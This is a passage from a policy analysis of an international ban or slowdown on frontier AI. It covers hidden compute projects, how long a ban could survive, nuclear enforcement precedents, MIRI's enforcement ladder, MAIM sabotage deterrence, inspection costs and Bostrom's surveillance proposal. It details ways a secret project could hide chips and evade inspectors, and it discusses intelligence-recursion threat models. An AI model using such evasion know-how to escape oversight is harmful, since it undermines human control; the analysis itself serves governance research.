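Any of these projects could break the treaty almost at once. The treaty would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, which 10,000 chips would exceed in about seven hours. But a project could break the limit without building something dangerous, because Scher and colleagues set it low on purpose, partly as a buffer against better algorithms.

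Developers rarely publish the size of their newest runs, so the comparison with 2026 is rough. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3 as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 3, they would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in early 2026 and 8 × 10^27 by the end of the year. In a year, a project with 10,000 chips would fall far short of the end-of-2026 figure, one with 500,000 could almost match it, and one with 1.5 million could more than double it.

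These figures could be too high or too low. Chips can work about twice as fast when they use less precise arithmetic. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, assumes this speedup and finds that about 20,000 H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in two years. But dividing the chips among many small sites wastes much of their computing power. Rahman calculates that a 10^26 FLOP run on very small sites would take $3.8 billion of hardware and produce a model no better than one from an ordinary run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

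A secret project could also train for longer than a year, but there is a limit to how long this is worthwhile. A run that ends on a given date gains compute in proportion to its length, T. It also loses by starting early, because it is stuck with older chips, older methods and a smaller budget. If these improve at a combined rate g, the value of the run is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest when:

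T = 1/g

At today's rates of improvement, the best length for a training run is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that under a strict treaty, hardware would improve by 6 percent a year and algorithms by 50 percent, while spending would grow by 3 percent, which would make the best length about two years. A ban would slow everyone else down and so give cheaters more time to finish a single run, but they would also have to stay hidden for longer.

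### Why a secret project might need ten years

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that the owner of the hidden chips would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. This baffled one reader, because open developers in the same scenario are only about a year from superintelligence when the pause begins.

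A secret project would progress slowly mainly because developers need many experiments as well as one large training run. In the scenario's branch about a secret Chinese project, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world would have about 100 million available for AI research, or 200 times as many. If research speed were proportional to compute, the secret project would need 200 years to do one year of open work. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because people can choose their experiments more carefully when chips are scarce.

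The table shows two milder assumptions. Research speed grows with the square root of compute in the first and with compute to the power 0.3 in the second, though both exponents are invented.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Years to do one year of open work, power 0.5 | Years, power 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 16 |
| 500,000 | 14 | 5 |
| 1.5 million | 8 | 3.5 |

A delay of more than a decade is therefore plausible for a project with 500,000 chips, but it isn't a safe assumption. The AI Futures Project's team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains very uncertain.

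Some experiments also have to happen one after another. Berg and Ho found that an open US national project with 27 million H100-equivalents (18 times the AI Futures Project's median for hidden chips) could carry out a 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run by the end of 2027. But they warn that developers usually have to test their methods at intermediate sizes first, which takes time however many chips they have. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and required much more human effort than expected, perhaps partly for this reason.

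A secret project would also struggle to recruit leading researchers unnoticed. The MIRI researcher who estimated the number of hidden chips guesses that losing the 500 most important people would slow algorithmic progress to about a third of its current speed.

The project would also need technicians. At the failure rate Meta had when it trained Llama 3, a training run would be interrupted every five hours on 10,000 chips and every six minutes on 500,000. Most interruptions don't require a repair. Parshall estimates that a technician would have to work on each group of 16 chips about once a year, which comes to roughly 31,000 times a year for 500,000 chips. Each technician could reveal the project, and the project could not openly buy replacement parts.

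### What would shorten the delay?

A secret project would catch up much faster if it could use other people's discoveries. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, 10,000 chips could do after five years what 2.4 million can do today. At the high end, they could match 600,000 of today's chips after one year. Barnett considers this progress almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a method.

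The research that Plan A requires companies to publish would also help a secret project. Partly for this reason, Plan A calls for most progress to come from adding chips, which a secret project can't copy.

Keeping discoveries within the two governments might not solve the problem. The commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement who wanted penalties for spreading new methods also proposed placing Chinese officials in American AI companies, and vice versa. Another commenter replied that if researchers then discovered an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it. Each could run the system on hidden chips, and neither could be sure that the other had not. The agreement would then depend on both governments being too afraid of the technology to use it.

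Starting the ban late would also shorten the delay. If companies have already trained a model that can do AI research when the ban begins, a secret project with a copy could skip years of work. Barnett notes that even if the companies deleted the model, it might be impossible to prove to other governments that every copy was gone.

The choice between a slowdown and a halt also matters. Under Plan A's slowdown, the open developers keep adding chips, so a project with 100,000 hidden chips falls further behind. Under a halt, the open developers stop advancing while the secret project continues. One Plan A author worries that such a project could become important by about 2040 even if governments had dismantled the chip industry. The advantage of a halt is that the secret project has fewer public discoveries to use and no growing stock of chips to draw on.

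### How long would a ban survive?

Suppose there is a fixed chance h each year that a secret project builds dangerous AI before anyone stops it. The chance that the ban survives n years is:

(1 − h)^n

| Yearly chance of secret success | Ban survives 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

A ten-year halt could work reasonably well with a 1 or 2 percent risk of failure each year, but a permanent ban could not. To keep the total risk to 1 percent, governments would have to hold the yearly risk to about 1 in 1,000 for a ten-year halt and 1 in 5,000 for a fifty-year ban.

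Nobody has measured this chance for AI, and nuclear history offers only a weak starting point. Allison and Herzog count four secret nuclear efforts that came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea, or about 0.11 a year. This is a rate of discovery, but the table uses the rate of undetected success. If monitors had found only half of all attempts, they would have missed another 0.11 a year. The yearly chance would then be 1.1 percent if a tenth of the missed projects succeeded, and 5.5 percent if half did. Reasonable guesses can therefore produce any row of the table.

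The table also leaves out the possibility that governments openly abandon the ban, which Astral Codex Ten considers the biggest risk of going too slowly. The START agreements on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI treaty had a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, and a secret project had a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the ban would have a 67 percent chance of avoiding both for ten years and a 13 percent chance of avoiding both for fifty. But some treaties do last, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is more than fifty years old.

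The collapse of an agreement may be more dangerous the later it happens. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, warns that if the world kept building chips during the agreement, a new race could begin with 10 or even 100 times as much compute. Under Plan A, governments would therefore destroy the data centers built after the agreement if it broke down. They probably would not do so at the start of a race unless they had arranged for the destruction in advance.

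### Would the risk rise or fall?

The yearly risk of a hidden project succeeding would probably be very low at first. A project that needs ten years can't succeed in its second, so assuming a constant 1 percent risk may be too pessimistic about the early years of a halt. Inspectors would also have a chance to find the project each year. If that chance were 20 percent, the project would have only an 11 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years.

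A hidden project's later progress depends largely on two opposing trends. Its chips wear out, and if inspectors controlled every new chip, the project could not replace them. Meanwhile, better algorithms let the remaining chips do more. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the hidden chips fail each year, since good data on their lifespan are lacking. After ten years, 35 percent would be left. But if algorithms improved by 50 percent a year, as Rahman assumes under a treaty, each remaining chip could do as much as 58 chips could at the start. The project would be about 20 times as capable as when it began. The two trends would cancel out if algorithms improved by about 11 percent a year. Limits on research may therefore matter more to a long ban than the search for the last few chips.

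Better algorithms would also let new projects use smaller sites, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of a ban to fail. Parshall's figures show how quickly the number of inspections could grow. Inspectors would need to make about 2,600 random visits a year to have a 95 percent chance of catching, within two years, a 10^26 FLOP run spread across many small sites in the United States. For a 10^25 FLOP run, which needs fewer sites, they would need about 24,000. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so even the larger number is possible. But if algorithms improved at Rahman's rate of 50 percent a year, the smaller run would become as useful as the larger one in less than six years. Parshall also assumes that inspectors never overlook hidden chips and that the electricity data are trustworthy, which they might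 not be if the government were cheating.

Monitoring could improve too. Plan A predicts that by 2040, reliable lie detectors and better ways of checking AI systems would make it possible to be very confident that no secret project existed. That would greatly lower the risk, but it depends on technology that does not exist yet.

The next table compares a constant risk with one that rises and one that falls. The numbers are again invented.

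| Yearly chance of secret success | Ban survives 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Starts at 0.2% and grows by a tenth each year | 97% | 8% | Almost 0% |
| Starts at 2% and shrinks by a tenth each year | 88% | 82% | 82% |

The three cases hardly differ over ten years. The ban with the rising risk does best over that period, but it does worst by far over fifty years. Governments could therefore begin a ten-year halt without knowing how the risk would change, as long as it started low. A permanent ban would need good evidence that the risk was falling. The early years could not provide much of it, because a slowly failing ban would look just as successful as a working one.

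## What happens after a violation is found?

Finding a forbidden project does not stop it. Other governments have to decide how to respond, and the project's owner may accept the consequences. Four nuclear programs ended very differently.

| Country | Discovery | Main response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1992 | Negotiations, then sanctions | First nuclear test in 2006 |
| Iraq | Reactor never hidden | Israeli air strike in 1981 | Reactor destroyed, secret program begun the next year |
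| Syria | 2007 | Israeli air strike the same year | Reactor destroyed, no known successor |
| Iran | 2002 | Sanctions, sabotage, a deal in 2015, air strikes in 2025 and 2026 | No known bomb, but uranium unaccounted for |

Some countries gave in more easily. Taiwan, which relied on the United States for its defense, closed its nuclear weapons program in 1988 under American pressure after a senior scientist defected with evidence of it. The United States and China, which have the most AI chips, have no protector that could press them in this way.

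### North Korea: discovered early, armed anyway

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples soon showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had reported. American satellite photographs pointed to two hidden waste sites, and in early 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of them. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty.

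Monitoring had detected North Korea's violation. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but a war could have devastated Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. The United States negotiated instead, and North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

The freeze lasted about eight years and collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The United States had long sanctioned the country, but the UN Security Council did not impose broad sanctions until five days after the test, 14 years after the inspectors' discovery.

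### Two reactors that Israel bombed

In June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Iraq had declared the reactor to the IAEA, but Israel feared it would produce plutonium for bombs.

People still disagree about whether the strike helped. Its defenders argue that it took away Iraq's most direct route to plutonium, and that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Critics reply that inspectors and French engineers would have made it hard to divert plutonium, and that the strike provoked the much larger secret program that inspectors uncovered in 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the strike set off a weapons program that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path.

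Syria's reactor is better evidence that force can work. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside a building in the Syrian desert. They showed a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon, and Israel bombed the building about six months later. Syria did not retaliate, and nobody has found evidence that it tried to build another reactor.

Syria had put everything into one building and relied on North Korean help, so it could not easily start over. An AI project with a single large data center and no source of new chips would be similarly vulnerable. A project spread across 20 small sites would be less vulnerable, like Iraq's after 1981.

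### Iran: a long delay and missing uranium

An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran more than four years later. According to Scher and colleagues, the United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010.

In the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its centrifuges and uranium in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened Iran's "breakout time" (the time needed to make enough material for one bomb) from two or three months to at least a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later went far beyond the limits.

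On June 12, 2025, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. IAEA inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the attack nine days later. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

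*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but that Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The IAEA estimates that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when it was attacked. That contains roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the amount whose loss the IAEA tries to detect. Inspectors have been unable to verify where the uranium is for a year and a half.

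The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, partly over its nuclear program. In June, Washington and Tehran agreed on a memorandum to end the fighting. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reports that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The head of the IAEA expected his inspectors to visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said the visits would happen only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The ceasefire collapsed in July. In the three months before the IAEA board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

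Twenty-four years after Natanz was exposed, Iran has no known bomb, so sanctions, sabotage, diplomacy and force may together have delayed one for a long time. But the bombing left inspectors knowing much less about the program. An attack on a data center could have the same effect, because the owner could move the surviving chips somewhere unknown, and copies of a trained model might already be in another city.

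### Deterrence by denial and by punishment

Governments would rather deter violations than respond to them with bombs. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by one of the draft treaty's authors, distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial convinces a government that its project will fail, for example because others will destroy the data center. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty, such as sanctions, that would leave the government worse off even if the project succeeded.

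Denial tends to be more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate, but the threat has to make failure almost certain. Punishment may not deter a government that expects superintelligence to give it lasting dominance, because it may think that sanctions will no longer matter once it has succeeded.

The essay lists seven conditions for deterrence. There must be a red line that anyone pursuing the forbidden goal has to cross, and others must be able to monitor it and state it clearly. The government making the threat must be believably able and willing to carry it out. The threatened harm must outweigh the potential gain, and the other side must care about both.

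### MIRI's enforcement ladder

MIRI's draft treaty turns these threats into a procedure.

| Stage | What governments may do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Ask another government to explain suspicious activity | Acknowledgment in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days |
| Inspection | Send inspectors to a suspected site | Access within 24 hours |
| Pressure | Demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, impose sanctions, freeze assets, refuse visas | None |
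| Protective action | Hack the project, seize its chips, destroy its hardware | None |

Protective actions are a last resort, but governments may skip the earlier steps in an emergency. A government that attacks must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. The other members promise in advance not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the attack. The five-day limit is half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and Scher and colleagues think it may still be too long.

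The Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, has to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The other could still take protective action if it had credible evidence, but it would have lost the most peaceful way to get that evidence.

All this assumes, as Scher and colleagues expect, that once leaders understand the threat from superintelligence, they will accept measures as strong as limited military action to stop it.

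The premise is plausible for governments that enforce the ban but less so for those that break it. A leader who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would have little reason to build it in secret. The likely violator is a leader who thinks the danger is exaggerated and stands to gain the most by winning. The enforcers therefore have to convince this leader that they are frightened enough to attack, even though he or she considers their fear irrational.

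### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A different proposal relies on threats without first requiring a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and each state holds back because it expects this response. The rivals could begin with covert sabotage, then launch open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centers.

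The main red line in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI.

One objection is that sabotage only delays a project. If a training run is corrupted, its developers can go back to an earlier copy of the model. MIRI's essay notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the essay mentions, both sides sabotaged each other and kept going. Researchers at the think tank RAND add that a government loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well try.

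Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. They argue that small attacks warn a rival that larger ones may follow, push it toward less dangerous methods, and force it to spend money on protection that could have gone to research. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but a weaker defense of it as a substitute for alignment, because a delayed project can still succeed.

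Critics also say that the red line is too blurred. AI already does part of the research at leading companies and does a little more each month, so no single step would clearly justify an attack. Foreign governments would also have trouble telling when the line had been crossed. MAIM's supporters want to use threats to obtain inspections, but MIRI's essay points out that this is circular, because without inspections a government cannot tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with vague limits. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid.

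Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either superpower could gain a decisive lead, since China and the United States are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming advantage. If so, a rival has a strong motive for sabotage but less time to carry it out.

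Other critics fear that governments would attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja agree this could happen but blame the AI race. They think agreed escalation steps and better inspections would reduce the danger. They also warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

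*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stability also requires that each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learn to resist hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles will remain. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to harden their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. That advice is hard to reconcile with the need to protect models from theft, because good security keeps out both thieves and saboteurs.

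Their essay, written in September 2025, compares MAIM to the American effort to preempt Iran's nuclear program. The comparison has become less encouraging since then. The attackers had overwhelming military superiority and a small number of known targets, but still lost track of the uranium.

MIRI's essay concludes that the red line should come much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Such a line is easier to see, and a government that crossed it would still have a lot of work to do. But people would have to give up some of the benefits of more advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja also see threats as a path toward verified agreements, so the two proposals differ more over how much AI development to allow than over inspections.

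### A violator with nuclear weapons

None of the countries whose nuclear sites Israel or the United States bombed had a nuclear weapon. The United States and China both do, and between them they own most of the hardware that a ban would have to control. A leader thinking about attacking a rival's data center would have to weigh the danger of AI against the danger of nuclear war. A rough formula for the benefit is:

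reduction in risk = chance the project is real × chance it would cause a catastrophe × chance the attack prevents it

The next table uses invented numbers, except that 10 percent is close to the risk of extinction that MIRI attributes to many experts.

| Leader | Project is real | It would cause a catastrophe | Attack prevents it | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears AI, has good evidence | 90% | 10% | 50% | 4.5 points |
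| Fears AI, has weak evidence | 30% | 10% | 50% | 1.5 points |
| Doubts the danger, has good evidence | 90% | 1% | 50% | 0.45 points |

If the attack had a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, and the leader considered that war as bad as the AI catastrophe, only the first leader would attack. MIRI's premise about frightened leaders is therefore essential when the violator has nuclear weapons. It matters much less when the violator is a weak state, because attacking it is less risky.

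A rival superpower could choose a milder response, such as a cyberattack or sanctions. It could also abandon the ban and restart its own AI program. That threat is credible, but carrying it out would bring back the race the ban was meant to prevent.

### Ambiguous evidence

Syria's reactor shows how much proof leaders may want before they act. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building held a reactor, but they were not confident that Syria had a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to bomb the reactor. Israel had the same photographs but was less willing to accept the risk.

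Evidence that a data center has broken the rules would usually be weak. Thousands of lawful buildings contain similar equipment, and even an inspector who finds undeclared chips may not know what they were used for. Acting on weak evidence can be disastrous, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed. A violator could also exploit the uncertainty by taking many small steps, each too minor to justify an attack.

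MIRI's treaty would partly solve this problem by making it a violation just to hide the chips, so inspectors would not have to prove that anyone was building superintelligence. But a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would hardly justify an air strike, so governments would still have to judge how dangerous it was before choosing a response.

### Governments outside the agreement

A government that never signed the treaty has not violated it. The coalition would still refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines for making them, except in unusual cases, and could also stop it from renting chips in member countries. Because the United States, China and their partners control nearly all production, most outsiders would have to make do with the chips they already had. Enforcement looks easiest in this situation, provided that smugglers do not supply more chips.

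Force would be harder to justify. Scher and colleagues argue that the right of self-defense in the UN Charter may have to cover preemptive attacks on superintelligence projects. Governments have been reluctant to interpret the right that broadly. In 1981 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Members of the AI treaty would promise to tolerate such attacks, but that promise would not bind an outsider or its allies.

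A member could also leave, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, compared with three under that treaty. During those twelve months, the departing government would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. A government that left to build superintelligence would probably refuse, but its refusal would be clear evidence of a violation, and the draft also allows protective actions against former members.

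### Is there enough time?

A response succeeds only if the governments can confirm the evidence, decide what to do and stop the project before it finishes. The following times are illustrative.

| Step | Quick response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the evidence | 1 month | 6 months |
| Decide | 1 month | 6 months |
| Act and stop the project | 1 month | 12 months |
| Total | 3 months | 24 months |

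The quick response would take half as long as Israel took to bomb Syria's reactor after getting photographs of it. The slow response would take less than half the time between the exposure of Natanz and the first UN sanctions on Iran.

The time left to respond depends on when monitors find the project. At today's pace of improvement, the longest worthwhile training run lasts about four and a half months, and under a strict treaty it might last about two years.

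| When monitors find the project | Months left | Quick response | Slow response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year before a 4.5-month run begins | 16.5 | In time | Too late |
| At the start of a 4.5-month run | 4.5 | In time | Too late |
| Halfway through a 4.5-month run | About 2 | Too late | Too late |
| Halfway through a two-year run | 12 | In time | Too late |

A project that needed ten years of experiments would leave enough time even for the slow response, if monitors found it early. But a project that began with a stolen model might need only months. MAIM's critics and supporters disagree in particular about how long the final stage would take. MIRI's essay considers it plausible that an intelligence recursion would be too fast for any response, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the step from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Even within that range,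 a recursion of two months would be too fast for the quick response in the table.

Governments can save time by agreeing in advance on how to respond. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries negotiate when to slow down rather than how fast to develop AI. They would choose warning signs, such as a sudden increase in computing or in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and agree which work must pause when those signs appear. The pause could then begin before anyone had a dangerous model.

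A fast procedure for restoring sanctions is useful only if governments are willing to start it. Under the 2015 Iran deal, if a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, six years after Iran began to exceed the deal's limits and two months after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

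An agreement can also slow a violator down. The Iran deal did this by limiting centrifuges and uranium, and MIRI's draft agreement would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips factories may produce each year. A government that broke the agreement would then start with fewer chips, and the others would have more time to stop it.

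## What would monitoring and prohibition cost?

Even a ban that stops every violator burdens the people who obey it. Governments must pay for inspections, and companies and their customers lose some of the benefits of better AI. People may lose privacy and the freedom to do research, while whoever enforces the ban gains power over everyone else. These burdens add to the risk of war and the exposure of secrets to inspectors.

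### Paying for the inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, offers a comparison for the cost of monitoring AI. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allots €171.4 million (about $200 million) to nuclear verification for 2026, or 39 percent of the agency's regular operating budget. *Safeguards* (IAEA, 2022) puts the department's staff at about 870, including roughly 275 inspectors who regularly visited nuclear sites. The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 2024. Dividing the 2026 budget for verification by the number of checks in 2024 gives about €57,000 per check, including the cost of laboratories and office staff.

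AI inspectors might have to stay at a site permanently. If governments stationed ten at each of the world's roughly 500 data centers above 10 MW, at $250,000 per inspector per year, the 5,000 inspectors would outnumber the IAEA's by 18 to 1 and cost $1.25 billion a year. By comparison, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) projects that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centers in 2026, and the whole world almost $1 trillion.

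The monitoring equipment could cost far more than the inspectors. For $1 trillion worth of hardware, Cankaya's cost limit of 10 percent of the hardware's value would be $100 billion, and the ideal of 1 percent would be $10 billion.

Owners might still think the monitoring equipment was worth the price if they would otherwise have to switch off their chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW data center earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Such a site costs about $3.8 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's cost model, so even if the monitoring equipment cost 10 percent of that, it would equal only about two months' revenue.

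Governments don't reliably pay even small bills. The United States and China are together responsible for 45 percent of the IAEA's budget, and both have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the agency's head warned that it had enough money to operate only until mid-August. More than half of its members had not yet paid for the year, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). In a separate statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, almost a third of what members owed for that year.

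The IAEA's regular budget pays for inspections, but developing better methods depends heavily on voluntary contributions, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). That would be a serious weakness in an AI inspectorate, which would need new tools whenever chips or training methods changed. The United States and China would be the main countries under inspection, and either could also weaken the inspectors by paying late. A levy of 0.1 percent on data-center spending would be harder to withhold. At 2026 levels it would raise about $1 billion a year, five times what the IAEA spends on verification.

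### What companies would lose

Under the halt in MIRI's draft treaty, owners could still run today's models, so a data center would keep much of its value as long as customers wanted to use it. Owners would lose most on chips bought for training and research, and on sites built in the expectation of much better models.

The write-down depends on how many of those chips could switch to serving customers. With $1 trillion worth of equipment, the owners would lose $200 billion if a halt left a fifth of it without a use, and $500 billion if it left half. The actual loss could be larger, because chips released from training would compete for the same customers and push down prices.

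Advance notice would reduce the write-down. Companies replace their chips and servers every three to six years, so if governments announced a halt several years ahead, owners could wear out most of their equipment and order less. But cheaters could use those years to hide chips, so negotiators could not safely offer much notice.

A slowdown would cost investors much less than a halt. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100 MW American data center one year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value. The table is based on the assumption that each further year of delay costs another 5.5 percent of the remaining value. It covers 260 such sites, about as many as $1 trillion would buy.

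| Delay | Share of value lost | Loss per site | Loss for 260 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5% | $0.55 billion | $140 billion |
| 5 years | 25% | $2.5 billion | $640 billion |
| 10 years | 43% | $4.3 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Never opens | 100% | $10 billion | $2.6 trillion |

Only the first row's loss per site comes from their model, which assumes that one site is delayed while its competitors open on time, and that its owner has not yet bought most of the chips. Delays are much more expensive once the chips have been bought and sit idle. Shutting down a working 100 MW site for a year would lose up to $2.4 billion in revenue and save little, because electricity usually costs less than a tenth of revenue.

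Under a slowdown like Plan A, companies would keep adding chips and selling gradually better models, so their losses would probably be closer to the top of the table. A halt could last decades. Data centers that could cover their costs by running today's models might still open, but losses on those that needed better models would be near the bottom of the table.

### Medicine and science that arrive later

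Researchers could keep using existing models during a halt, but they would lose whatever better models might have added, including treatments for people who will otherwise die. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "bleeding world hypothesis" for the idea that waiting does great harm in this way.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that more capable AI could prevent half of these deaths. Each year of delay would then lead to 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented, or about 0.4 percent of the world's 8 billion people. A one-year delay would save lives on balance only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. A ten-year halt would have to lower it by about 4 points. A fifty-year ban would have to lower it by about 19 points, which is more than the entire 10 percent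 risk that, according to MIRI, many experts estimate.

This calculation overstates the case against delay in some ways. New treatments take years to test, even if a very capable AI designs them, so the first years of a halt would probably cause far fewer deaths. The calculation also ignores everyone who would be born later if humanity survived, and people who give those lives much weight will accept a far longer wait. A long ban could still do enormous harm, and the harm would grow every year. A slowdown would do less harm because doctors and scientists would get somewhat better models in the meantime.

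### Bostrom's argument for watching everyone

Bostrom's paper mainly argues that some technologies may be containable only by pervasive surveillance. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

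Bostrom illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Real bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. But suppose anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A ban on physics research would probably have failed, because physicists would have wondered why their departments had closed, and some would have worked out the secret and told others. Confiscating the materials would have failed too, because glass and metal are everywhere.

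The vulnerable world hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

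Threats of punishment would not be enough, because some people would cause mass destruction even if it killed them. If only one person in a million were like this, there would be 8,000 worldwide, and governments would have to catch each of them before they acted.

Bostrom therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software examines the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behavior. The officers can then question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how governments could misuse such a system.

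Bostrom calculates that governments could monitor the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people, that is $1.1 trillion a year, slightly more than the world is spending on data centers in 2026. The $140 is hypothetical, and Bostrom does not work out what the equipment and staff would actually cost. He suggests that the savings from preventing ordinary crime could more than cover the cost of the system.

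### The risk of permanent tyranny

A government that could see and hear everyone could also stop opposition before it organized. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a majority could use it to suppress unpopular ways of life. He warns that if people with a harmful ideology captured a world government, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Even a surveillance system left on standby would be a form of "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on.

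This risk accumulates over time, like the risk that a ban will fail. If a surveillance system had a 0.5 percent chance each year of coming under the control of a lasting tyranny, the chance would reach 22 percent over fifty years and 39 percent over a hundred. A permanent ban that relied on such a system would forever have to prevent both secret AI projects and a tyrannical takeover of the system.

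Bostrom suggests dividing control of a monitoring system so that it can operate only if several independent parties agree. He also argues that a carefully designed system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a crisis. That is possible, but a frightened government would then have a system ready to use, and might remove its protections.

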